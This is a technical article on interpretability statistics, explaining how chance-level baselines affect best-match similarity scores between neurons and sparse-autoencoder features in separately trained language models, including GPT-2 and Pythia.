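# Chance-Level Similarity in Best-Match Comparisons of Units and Features Across Neural Networks

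## What does it mean to match a unit in one network with a unit in another?

Unit matching compares two neural networks one component at a time. A researcher takes a component of one trained network, finds the component of the other that behaves most like it, and records how similar the two are. Repeating this for thousands of components gives a measure of how much the networks have in common. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use the method mainly to argue about whether networks trained separately learn the same things.

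Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. The four finished within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy, but they could still work quite differently inside, so the researchers compared them neuron by neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a general claim that they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described the claim as speculative and their evidence as anecdotal.

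If the universality claim is true, lessons from one network apply to others, and Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they thought, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and study those. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distinguishes a strong version of the claim, that models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from a weak version, that they share principles but may implement them quite differently. The paper measures how similar the models' feature spaces are, which comes closer to testing the weak version.

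### Neurons and dictionary features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list, and each number in the new list is one neuron's output for that input, called its activation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the neurons that researchers match usually sit in the so-called MLP layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the activation of neuron j as

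aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is the vector entering the layer, wⱼ holds the neuron's learned input weights, bⱼ is a learned offset and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights from random starting values, which a number called the random seed determines. Changing the seed and nothing else is about the smallest change that produces a second network, and Gurnee and colleagues chose it for that reason: agreement between seeds should put a rough ceiling on agreement between models that differ more.

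Suppose a researcher runs N inputs through a layer of D neurons and records every activation in a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines this table as the layer's representation. Each column holds one neuron's activations, so comparing two neurons by their behaviour means comparing two columns.

Single neurons are often hard to compare because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere with one another.

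A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that tries to undo this packing. It takes the activation vector h of a layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and then  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero, either through a penalty or by retaining only the k largest entries. Each position i in z is one dictionary feature, and zᵢ is its activation. Row i of W_enc is the feature's encoder direction, along which the SAE reads the feature out of h. Column i of W_dec is its decoder direction, which the SAE adds back in proportion to zᵢ. Dictionaries can be far larger than the layers they describe: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*,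 trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on one layer of 512 neurons. From here on, "unit" means anything that researchers compare one at a time across networks, whether a neuron or a dictionary feature.

### Correlation and cosine

The commonest measure of similarity between two units is the Pearson correlation of their activations. If unit i in network A has activation aᵢ(t) on input t, and unit j in network B has bⱼ(t), then over N shared inputs

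r(i, j) = (1/N) Σₜ [(aᵢ(t) − μᵢ)/σᵢ] × [(bⱼ(t) − μⱼ)/σⱼ]

where μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The value is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when there is no linear relation. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores the scale of the activations. They also repeated their pairing with mutual information, a measure that picks up nonlinear dependence too, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

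Correlating units across two networks requires only that both receive the same inputs, so the networks can differ in width, depth or architecture. Language models need an extra alignment step because two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which compares models of up to 30 billion parameters, keeps only the text boundaries that both tokenizers share and averages each neuron's activations over the tokens that overlap each resulting span. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) steps through several token streams in parallel, closes a window whenever all of them decode to the same text, and takes each model's activation at the last token of the window.

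The other common measure is the cosine between two weight directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This needs no inputs, but it requires u and v to lie in the same space, and directions in two separately trained networks do not. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and that one representation may be a rotated copy of another and still carry the same content. Coordinate 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other, and if the widths differ, the dot product is undefined.

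Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network do share a space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compare pairs of such SAEs that differ only in their training seed, using the cosine similarity of their encoder directions and of their decoder directions. Results like theirs are evidence about whether SAE training gives the same dictionary twice when the network stays fixed, not about universality across networks.

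A high score on either measure also does not fully establish what the units do. Bricken and colleagues found two features in separately trained one-layer models that both fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the models' next-token predictions were negatively correlated. Almost all of the disagreement was over tokens that were implausible anyway. When they weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, activation similarity and similarity of effect mostly agreed, and they judged activation correlation a good proxy in models that small. Olah and colleagues had raised a harder problem, which adjusting for chance cannot solve. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly on ordinary photographs even though they are importantly different features.

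### The best match

Since order is arbitrary, nobody can know in advance which unit in network B is the counterpart of unit i. Paulo and Belrose make the point with a thought experiment in which someone shuffles the features of an SAE. The shuffled copy computes the same function and contains the same features, yet a comparison position by position would find almost nothing in common. So a researcher scores unit i against every candidate j in the other network and keeps the largest value:

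sᵢ = maxⱼ s(i, j)

Here s can be a correlation or a cosine, and sᵢ is the best-match score of unit i. *Towards Universality* (2024), for example, scores each SAE feature from the transformer Pythia by its highest correlation, over a million tokens, with any SAE feature from Mamba, a model with a different architecture. Each SAE has 24,576 features. The score is not symmetric. The best match for unit i may have a better match than i, and several units may share the same best match, so some researchers impose stricter pairing rules.

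Researchers usually summarize match scores by setting a threshold and reporting the match rate, the share of units whose match passes it. Paulo and Belrose counted 42% of features as shared between two SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M, using a cutoff of 0.7 on both encoder and decoder cosines. They used one-to-one pairing, but report that taking the maximum cosine instead leaves the share essentially unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues state that no principled threshold exists.

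The problem comes from taking the maximum. The table below shows invented correlations between four units in one network and five candidates in another. None of the units is related to any of the candidates, and the values scatter around zero about as much as they would with 100 independent inputs.

| Unit | Cand. 1 | Cand. 2 | Cand. 3 | Cand. 4 | Cand. 5 | Row average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
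| A | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The twenty entries average about −0.01, close to the expected value of zero. The four best matches average 0.115 and are all positive, as we would expect. If each entry is equally likely to be negative or positive, independently of the rest, a best match is negative only when all five candidates are, which happens in one row out of 32 on average. Adding candidates can raise the maximum but never lower it, and real comparisons have thousands of candidates.

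This makes published scores hard to interpret on their own. Bricken and colleagues report that features in one dictionary had a median best-match correlation of 0.72 with features in another, compared with 0.46 for neurons in the two underlying models. They take the gap as a sign that features are more universal than neurons, and they may well be right. But each feature's best match came from 4,096 candidates and each neuron's from 512, and we can't tell from the two medians alone how much of the gap is due to the larger pool.

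A score needs to be compared with a null distribution, which is the distribution it would have if a stated kind of correspondence were absent. The chance level is a typical best-match score under that distribution. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a similarity score uninterpretable without such a baseline. They build theirs by holding one network's activations fixed and shuffling the rows of the other's, so that each input's activations in the first network are paired with those of a random input in the second. They compare whole layers and study the maximum over pairs of layers, but the arithmetic of taking a maximum is the same for units.

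### Sampling noise and structural overlap

The definition says "a stated kind of correspondence" because a best match can be high by chance for two quite different reasons.

One is sampling noise. A correlation computed from finitely many inputs is an estimate, and for two unrelated units it differs from zero by roughly 1/√N, given N independent inputs, or about 0.1 for a hundred inputs and 0.001 for a million. Taking the maximum then selects the largest of these errors, as in the table, but enough data makes them negligible.

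Sampling noise can make wide layers look more alike than narrow ones. Gröger and colleagues consider two independent representations with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, where each dimension has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the others in its representation. With n inputs, each of the d₁d₂ sample covariances between the representations has an expected square of 1/(n − 1), so the expected sum of the squares is d₁d₂/(n − 1). At a fixed number of inputs, wider networks therefore score as more similar on measures built from that sum. This effect shrinks as n grows.

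More data does not reduce structural overlap. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, any target direction in that plane lies within 36° of one of them, so its best-match cosine is at least about 0.81. Every unit would pass a cutoff of 0.7, even though the five directions were placed without regard to any target. The calculation has no estimation error that more data could remove.

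Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so any two directions are much less likely to be close by chance, but they also hold far more candidates for a match. The dictionaries in *Towards Universality* have 32 features for every dimension of the space they describe, and features need not spread evenly over that space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs had, as a group, an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills) of only 59 to 65% of the layer's width, against about 80% for the features that nearly always reappeared. These rarely reappearing features occupied much the same region from run to run, though their individual directions differed. By definition they mostly fail the 0.7 cutoff, so crowding into a shared region is not enough to get them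 past it, but it should still raise their scores.

The same geometry applies to correlations, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's mean. With a million tokens, each list has a million entries, but both networks are reading the same text, and much of what their units respond to may depend on a smaller number of properties of that text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's position in the context, to one particular word, or to a part of speech. If the units of two layers are different mixtures of the same properties, some unit in the second layer will resemble a given unit in the first. Li and colleagues reported a similar result in 2015, when they found that groups of units in several networks spanned the same low-dimensional spaces, although the individual units differed.

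A correlation that arises this way is real and would recur on new text. It reflects what the two layers have in common overall, and would exist even if no unit in one had a counterpart in the other. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. If those tokens were independent, the sampling noise in a single correlation would be about 0.0001. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the noise is higher, but a substantial chance score with that many tokens would still point to structural overlap for all but the most rarely active units.

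Shuffling the inputs cannot measure this overlap, because it removes all the similarity that comes from both networks processing the same text and leaves only sampling noise. A baseline for structural overlap has to keep the inputs paired and preserve the layer's overall content, while scrambling only the individual units.

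## How similar is the best match when nothing is shared?

In the invented table above, five unrelated candidates and about 100 inputs gave an average best match of 0.115, which is close to what probability theory predicts. With n independent inputs, the noise in each correlation is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.1 here. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, so the best of five such correlations should average about 0.116. The same argument works for thousands of candidates.

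### The best of p candidates

Suppose one unit faces p unrelated candidates, and write Q(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. On average, p × Q(z) of the candidates will have a correlation above z/√n. If we raise z until this expected count falls to one, we get a reasonable estimate of the best score:

best match ≈ z/√n, where Q(z) = 1/p

The estimate z is slightly below the median best match. All p candidates fall below z with probability (1 − 1/p)^p, about 37% for large p, so the best match exceeds it about 63% of the time. Using an upper tail of (ln 2)/p, or about 0.69/p, instead of 1/p gives the median. With 32,768 candidates, z is 4.01 and the median is 4.09, a difference that rarely matters.

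A common shortcut avoids the normal table. For large z, Q(z) is close to e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/p and taking logarithms gives

z²/2 + ln z + ½ ln(2π) = ln p

Dropping the two smaller terms on the left gives z ≈ √(2 ln p), and a best match of about √(2 ln p / n). This approximation is too high because the dropped terms are positive. For 32,768 candidates, it gives z as 4.56 instead of 4.01, an error of 14%, and for a trillion it would still be 6% too high.

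In this formula, the chance level is much more sensitive to n than to the number of candidates, p. Because p enters only through the square root of its logarithm, doubling the chance level requires either raising p to roughly its fourth power or cutting n to a quarter.

The language model GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons (24 layers of 4,096). If a researcher compares an unrelated neuron with each of them, z is 4.26. Over 100 million independent tokens, the number Gurnee and colleagues used, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.00043 (0.00048 by the shortcut). Even if dependence between tokens cut the useful sample a hundredfold, that correlation would rise only to about 0.004, far below a best-match correlation of 0.2 or 0.3.

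### The exact law

The normal approximation is good when n is large and poor when it is small. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, give the exact probability density of a correlation r between two unrelated columns of n numbers:

f(r) = Γ((n−1)/2) / [√π Γ((n−2)/2)] × (1 − r²)^((n−4)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Equivalently, r² follows a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (n−2)/2. Very small samples show how different this can be from a normal curve. With two inputs every correlation is exactly 1 or −1. With four inputs every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the best of p candidates comes out near 1 − 2/p.

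The formula assumes that the columns have a spherical distribution, meaning one that looks the same after any rotation. A column of independent normal values is the standard example. But the proof requires this of only one column in each pair. The other can hold any values that are not all equal. In matching, the target unit therefore needs no particular distribution if the candidates are independent and spherical. Under the same condition, the target's p correlations are independent of one another, so the probability that the best match stays below t is exactly F(t)^p, where F(t) is the probability that a single correlation is below t.

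Cosines follow nearly the same distribution as correlations. If a candidate points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, its cosine c with a fixed target direction has density proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2), and c² follows a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d−1)/2. The variance of c is 1/d, so the dimension d takes the place of the number of inputs. Cai and Jiang attribute the small difference between the two formulas to the one degree of freedom that a correlation loses by subtracting the mean.

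Researchers who know this law can still misjudge a best match if they forget that it is the maximum over many candidates. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the law as a baseline for text embeddings and treats similarities beyond three standard deviations as significant, since more than 99.7% of random pairs fall inside that range. That threshold is sensible for a pair chosen in advance, but if a unit has 32,768 unrelated candidates, about 44 of them will have similarities more than three standard deviations above zero.

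How much does the best match vary from one unrelated unit to the next? Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, study exactly this situation of one target and p candidates. If the candidates are uncorrelated with each other and R is the largest correlation in absolute value, then as n and p grow

P(nR² − 2 ln p + ln ln p ≤ t) → exp(−e^(−t/2) / √π)

The right-hand side is a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the largest of many variables without heavy tails. If only positive correlations count, √π becomes 2√π. Adding candidates shifts this distribution without widening it, so the best match becomes more predictable in relative terms. With 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, 90% of best-match cosines lie between 0.135 and 0.167, so a single number describes the chance level well.

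### Candidates and dimensions

The table below uses the exact distribution of the cosine. Each entry is the chance level defined above, the score that on average one unrelated candidate in the pool exceeds. A correlation over n inputs behaves like a cosine in n − 1 dimensions, so the column for d dimensions also applies to correlations over d + 1 inputs.

| Candidates | d = 10,000 | d = 768 | d = 100 | d = 30 |
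|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.029 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.341 | 0.589 |
| 32,768 | 0.040 | 0.144 | 0.388 | 0.656 |
| 262,144 | 0.045 | 0.161 | 0.429 | 0.710 |

In the 768-dimensional column, the chance level rises by a little over 50% as the candidate pool grows 512-fold. In the row for 32,768 candidates, the chance level more than quadruples as the dimension drops 26-fold, from 768 to 30.

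In the comparison by Bricken and colleagues, features had eight times as many candidates as neurons, and their median best match was 0.26 higher. Under the spherical law, going from 512 to 4,096 candidates raises the chance-level best match by less than 0.1 at any fixed dimension. The larger pool therefore accounts for at most about a third of the gap. Chance could still explain part of the rest if features and neurons differ in how many dimensions they effectively fill or in how rarely they fire.

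The combination of 32,768 candidates and 768 dimensions comes from SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on an MLP output of Pythia-160M. If the decoder directions were spread uniformly at random, a feature's best match in another dictionary would have a cosine of about 0.15 (0.144 by the definition used in the table, with a median of 0.147). Paulo and Belrose also found that the average best-match cosine between seeds fell as the number of features increased. With random directions, it would rise slowly, so the fall must come from what the SAEs learned.

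With the same 32,768 candidates in 30 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.66 and the median about 0.67. The normal approximation gives 0.73 and the shortcut 0.83. Both are too high because a cosine can't exceed 1, and the exact distribution falls off faster than a normal curve as it approaches that limit. Even with nothing shared, about 17% of units would have a best match above the commonly used threshold of 0.7, compared with essentially none in 768 dimensions.

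This failure is easy to miss when looking at ordinary pairs. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) found that the angle between two random directions, suitably rescaled, has a nearly normal density in as few as five dimensions. In 30 dimensions, they could not distinguish its density from the normal curve on a plot. But the best of 32,768 candidates lies about four standard deviations out, where both curves are too close to zero to compare on a plot and small relative errors in the tail become large errors in the answer.

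### Effective dimension

The 30-dimensional case matters, even though no SAE works on a layer that narrow, because the directions in a wide layer may be anisotropic, meaning spread unevenly through the space. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined SAE dictionaries for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, and found them anisotropic.

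One common way to count the dimensions that a set of vectors really uses is the participation ratio. Let λᵢ be the variance of the vectors along the i-th principal axis, the axes being chosen so that the vectors are uncorrelated along them. Then

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes this as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. It equals the full width for an isotropic representation and 1 if all the variance lies along one axis. A representation with equal variance on 30 axes and none on the other 738 would have a value of 30.

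The participation ratio (PR) takes the place of d because the typical squared cosine between two independent directions with mean zero and the variances above is about 1/PR, where an isotropic space would give 1/d. The squared dot product of the two directions averages Σ λᵢ², and each has an average squared length of Σ λᵢ. The typical squared cosine is therefore about Σ λᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ)², which equals 1/PR.

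Using the participation ratio as the dimension in the formula matches the variance of the cosines but not always their maximum. Take a 768-dimensional space in which one axis carries 18% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 30, but the best match among 32,768 random candidates depends on the target. If the target has no component along the dominant axis, its best match is about 0.14, the same as in the isotropic case. If it has a typical component along that axis, its best match is about 0.4. Putting 30 into the formula would give 0.66, well above both. A shared average direction causes a different error, because it raises every cosine but a covariance computed after subtracting the mean doesn't include it.

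The effective dimension in practice depends on what one measures. The effective ranks that Gerasimov and colleagues report for the least reproducible features in GPT-2 decoders come to roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768. Their dictionaries hold 16,384 features, and the chance level for that many features is about 0.18 at 450 dimensions, compared with 0.14 at the full 768. The participation ratio tends to be lower than the effective rank of the same vectors, so 0.18 may be somewhat too low, but it is still far below 0.7. Assuming 30 dimensions is therefore a stress test for decoder directions like these, since their effective dimension is likely much higher.

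Activations can be much more concentrated than decoder directions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the same ratio to the energy of each MLP neuron, which is the sum of its squared activations over tokens. A single neuron with huge activations can bring the resulting count down to 1, whatever the width of the layer. In the middle layers of a 2-billion-parameter model whose width changes with depth, the count stayed at roughly 1,000. These figures don't carry over directly to matching units by Pearson correlation, which ignores each neuron's scale, so the relevant variances there are those of the standardised activations.

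### Candidates that resemble each other

So far the candidates have been independent of one another. Real neurons and features are not, and how this changes the best match's similarity depends on whether the target also has what makes the candidates alike.

If the target is unrelated to all 32,768 candidates, and those candidates are 4,096 distinct units in eight identical copies each, the effective number of comparisons is 4,096, because copies always score the same. Partial resemblance also reduces the effective number. Two similar candidates tend to score high or low together, so the second adds less chance of a high score. For normal variables, Šidák's inequality guarantees that the largest absolute value is never stochastically larger than it would be under independence. A calculation with the full p therefore overstates, if anything, the similarity expected from sampling noise. The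 difference is usually small. In 768 dimensions, removing seven-eighths of the candidates lowers the chance level only from 0.144 to 0.125.

If the target lies in the same few dimensions as the candidates, similarity among the candidates raises the best match expected by chance. The effective number of comparisons may still fall, which lowers the best match, but the effective dimension also falls, which raises it by much more. Redundancy within a layer can therefore make sampling noise slightly less of a problem and structural overlap much more of one.

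Fan and colleagues tested the first situation by simulation, with 1,000 candidates and sample sizes of 50, 100 and 200. They compared a version in which all the candidates were independent with one in which 500 of them had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The distribution of the best match changed only slightly. A rough calculation suggests that the best score among the 500 correlated candidates is typically only about 1.3 standard errors, because they mostly rise and fall together, while the best among the 500 independent ones is about 2.9. The best match would therefore nearly always come from the independent half, and its level would drop by about 7%, the same as if the correlated half were removed.

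When the correlations are too strong or too irregular for a formula, Fan and colleagues estimate the distribution with a multiplier bootstrap. For matching units, the method would first subtract each candidate's mean activation. It would then draw one random normal number for each input, multiply every candidate's activation on that input by it, and add up the products over all inputs to get one score per candidate. Finally, it would divide each score by that candidate's standard deviation and by √n, and record the largest in absolute value. Repeating this with new random numbers builds up the distribution of √n times the best correlation. In effect, the random numbers are the activations of an invented unit unrelated to the candidates. Because every candidate is compared with the same invented unit, candidates that resemble each other get similar scores, as they would with a real target.

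The method was accurate in their tests with 2,000 candidates and 400 to 1,200 observations. They simulated the cutoff that the best match should exceed 10% of the time. The bootstrap estimated that frequency at 9.1 to 9.5% for uncorrelated candidates and 9.4 to 10.2% for correlated ones. The theory assumes that observations are independent and don't have heavy tails, and activations on running text don't meet either assumption without further work.

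Local correlation may matter even less. In *Coherence of high-dimensional random matrices in a Gaussian case*, Boucher, Chauveau and Zani (2021) arrange the variables in a line, let each one correlate with its neighbours, and take the largest correlation among pairs farther apart. They prove that this maximum has the same limiting distribution as it would for independent variables, provided the bands of correlated neighbours grow slowly enough. In simulations with up to 5,000 observations, the fit to that limit improved as the sample grew. A layer in which each neuron resembles a few others should therefore behave almost as if all its neurons were independent, but this may not hold if most neurons share a strong common signal.

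Chance scores rise much faster when researchers match a unit to a combination of candidates instead of a single one. In an example by Fan and colleagues with 400 candidates and 160 observations, the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time was 0.30 for the best single candidate, 0.53 for the best combination of five, and 0.73 for the best combination of fifteen. They also reanalysed gene-expression data from 90 people, in which a standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene. The correlation between the gene's predicted and measured activity was 0.92, which was no better than chance. If all 47,292 measurements were independent, the best single one would reach about 0.42 by chance. In *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions*, Fan and Zhou (2015) extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes and found the same problem in a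 cancer data set, where a model using 40 genes to predict three-year survival did not significantly beat the best chance fit.

### The best pair anywhere

Much of the mathematical literature on chance correlations is about coherence, the largest absolute correlation among all pairs in a single set of p variables. Coherence is larger than a single unit's best match because it is the maximum over about p²/2 pairs. This roughly doubles the logarithm in the shortcut, so coherence is near 2√(ln p / n). Cai and Jiang (2011) proved this in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* for bounded data whenever ln p grows more slowly than n. Using this formula for a single unit's best match overstates the chance level by a factor of √2.

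The gap can be large in low-dimensional spaces. Cai, Fan and Jiang give an example with 50 random points in 30 dimensions, where the closest of the 1,225 pairs can have a correlation as high as 0.615 by chance. The best match for one chosen point among the other 49 would typically be only about 0.37.

Coherence is still the right baseline for the top of a ranking. Two unrelated dictionaries of 32,768 features form about a billion pairs. In 768 isotropic dimensions, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.21, while a typical feature's best match would have a cosine of 0.144. A researcher who shows the single most similar pair as an example should compare its cosine with 0.21.

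For spherical data, Cai and Jiang work out what happens to the coherence at every rate of growth in p. As n grows, the outcome depends on the ratio (ln p)/n:

- If the ratio goes to zero, the coherence goes to zero too, and 2√(ln p / n) describes it well.
- If the ratio approaches a positive constant β, the coherence settles at √(1 − e^(−4β)), strictly between 0 and 1.
- If the ratio grows without limit, the coherence goes to 1, so that some pair of unrelated variables looks almost identical.

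The simple form of the Gumbel limit breaks down earlier than this. Cai and Jiang show that it holds only if ln p is small compared with √n. For 32,768 candidates, ln p is 10.4, which is below √768 (27.7) but above √30 (5.5), so the 30-dimensional case belongs with the constant-ratio regime. For a single unit, the exponent −4β becomes −2β, and the limit formula gives 0.71. This is still too high, but it is closer to the exact value of 0.66 than the normal approximation's 0.73.

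### Where the normal approximation fails

The analysis so far assumes that candidates have normal or similarly well-behaved activations. For other activation distributions, the central limit theorem still makes a correlation roughly normal once n is large enough. But it takes a much larger n for the approximation to become good in the far tail of the correlation's distribution, where the best match comes from, than in the middle.

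The Gumbel limit fails if the data's tails are too heavy, and how heavy they can be depends on the number of variables, p. The first proof for coherence, in 2004, had p growing in proportion to n and required more than 30 finite moments, meaning that the average of |x|³⁰ and somewhat higher powers had to be finite. Later work reduced this to about six, according to *Limiting distributions for eigenvalues of sample correlation matrices from heavy-tailed populations* (2020). *Point process convergence for the off-diagonal entries of sample covariance matrices* (2020) obtains a Gumbel limit for covariances with between two and four finite moments, if p grows slowly enough. When p can grow exponentially in a power of n, no fixed number of moments is enough. Fan and colleagues cite the main theorem of *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) as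 showing that even the leading-order formula then needs tails that fall off exponentially.

These theorems don't establish whether a particular comparison is safe. Recorded activations are always finite, so every moment exists, but n may still be too small for the units being compared. It often is for units that rarely fire, because a single activation can be hundreds of standard deviations above the unit's mean. The problem arises when both units in a pair have such extreme activations, since the exact law holds for any target distribution if the candidates are normal.

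Suppose a target and 32,768 independent candidates are each switched on for 10 random tokens out of a million and off for the rest. Sharing one token with the target gives a candidate a correlation of 0.1. About three candidates will do so by chance, so the best match will usually be about 0.1, roughly 25 times the 0.004 that the normal formula gives.

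## What does a random rotation of the second network test?

The formulas so far describe unrelated units, so they leave out the structural overlap between two networks that process the same text. Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline that keeps this overlap and removes only the correspondence between individual neurons. They randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of the second network, then searched the mixtures for the best match.

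### The GPT-2 experiment

Their main comparison uses five copies of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, that differ in random seed. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, leaving out padding, newlines and the marker that opens each sequence. For every neuron in model a, they computed the correlation with every neuron in each of the other four models, which comes to about 9.7 billion correlations per pair of models. Storing the activations of two models would take a table of some 20 trillion numbers, so they computed the correlations from running sums for each neuron and each pair of neurons.

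For the baseline, let V be the activations of one layer of model m, with one row per neuron. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied V by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix R of independent normal random numbers. Each row of RV is a sum of all the neurons in the layer with random positive and negative weights. The 4,096 mixtures take the place of the 4,096 neurons, so the number of candidates and the text both stay the same. The excess correlation of neuron i is its best match among the real neurons minus its best match among the mixtures, averaged over the four models:

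ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

The index j runs over all the neurons of model m in the first term and over all its mixtures, from every layer, in the second term.

Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.27%, have an excess correlation above 0.5 (their paper also gives 1.23%). The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The distributions of raw, baseline and excess correlations are almost identical in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, but differ in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

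The neurons above 0.5 are usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and second most strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma. So the procedure picks out recognisable neurons, but we can't tell from this alone what the subtraction contributes.

### What the baseline measures

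Let v be the activations of the target neuron, standardised to mean zero and variance one. Let c be the list of covariances between v and the neurons in one layer of the other network, and let S be the covariance matrix of those neurons. A random mixture has weights g₁, g₂, … drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The covariance of v with the mixture is the sum of the products gᵢcᵢ. For a fixed set of activations this is a normal variable with standard deviation ‖c‖. The variance of the mixture is gᵀSg, which averages tr S, the sum of the neurons' variances, and stays close to that average when no few directions dominate the layer. The correlation between v and a random mixture therefore has a standard deviation of about

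s = ‖c‖ / √(tr S)

Since v has variance one, it linearly explains an amount cᵢ² of neuron i's variance, so s² is the share of the layer's total variance that v explains. If the neurons all have variance one, s is also the root-mean-square (RMS) of their correlations with v.

The best of p mixtures is then about z × s, with z from the normal table as before. For 4,096 candidates, z is 3.49. If the candidates have unit variance and come from a single layer, a neuron therefore has positive excess only if its best correlation is more than about 3.5 times its RMS correlation with the layer. If its 4,096 correlations were normally distributed around zero, the best would be about 3.5 times the RMS, and the excess would be close to zero. Comparing against this baseline in effect tests whether one candidate stands out from the rest more than would be expected under a normal distribution.

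For larger values of s, v contributes noticeably to the variance of the best mixtures as well as to their covariance. If the rest of the layer's variance is spread over many independent directions, a better approximation is

baseline ≈ z s / √(1 + s²(z² − 1))

The table applies this to four invented layers of 4,096 neurons, ignoring sampling noise. All the neurons have unit variance except in the last row.

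| Layer in the second network | Variance explained by v | Best neuron | Baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact copy of v, the rest independent | 0.02% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Every neuron correlated 0.1 with v | 1% | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| 105 exact copies of v, the rest independent | 2.6% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| One copy of v with half the layer's variance | 50% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

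The first two layers carry nearly the same information about v. Suppose one neuron in the first layer is v, and each neuron in the second is a small amount of v plus independent noise. A linear regression on all 4,096 neurons in the second layer would average out most of the noise and predict v with a correlation of 0.99, while no single neuron gets above 0.1. A random mixture of these neurons also averages out some of the noise if its weights happen to lean towards one sign. The best of 4,096 mixtures reaches 0.33, which is higher than the best single neuron, so the excess is negative.

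The other two rows show that an exact counterpart doesn't guarantee a large excess. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a sequence. If 105 exact copies of v were in one layer, the mixtures would contain so much of v that the excess for a perfect match would barely exceed the 0.5 threshold. And because a correlation can't exceed 1, no neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can pass. By the same formula, the baseline exceeds 0.5 once v explains more than about 2.7% of the variance of one layer.

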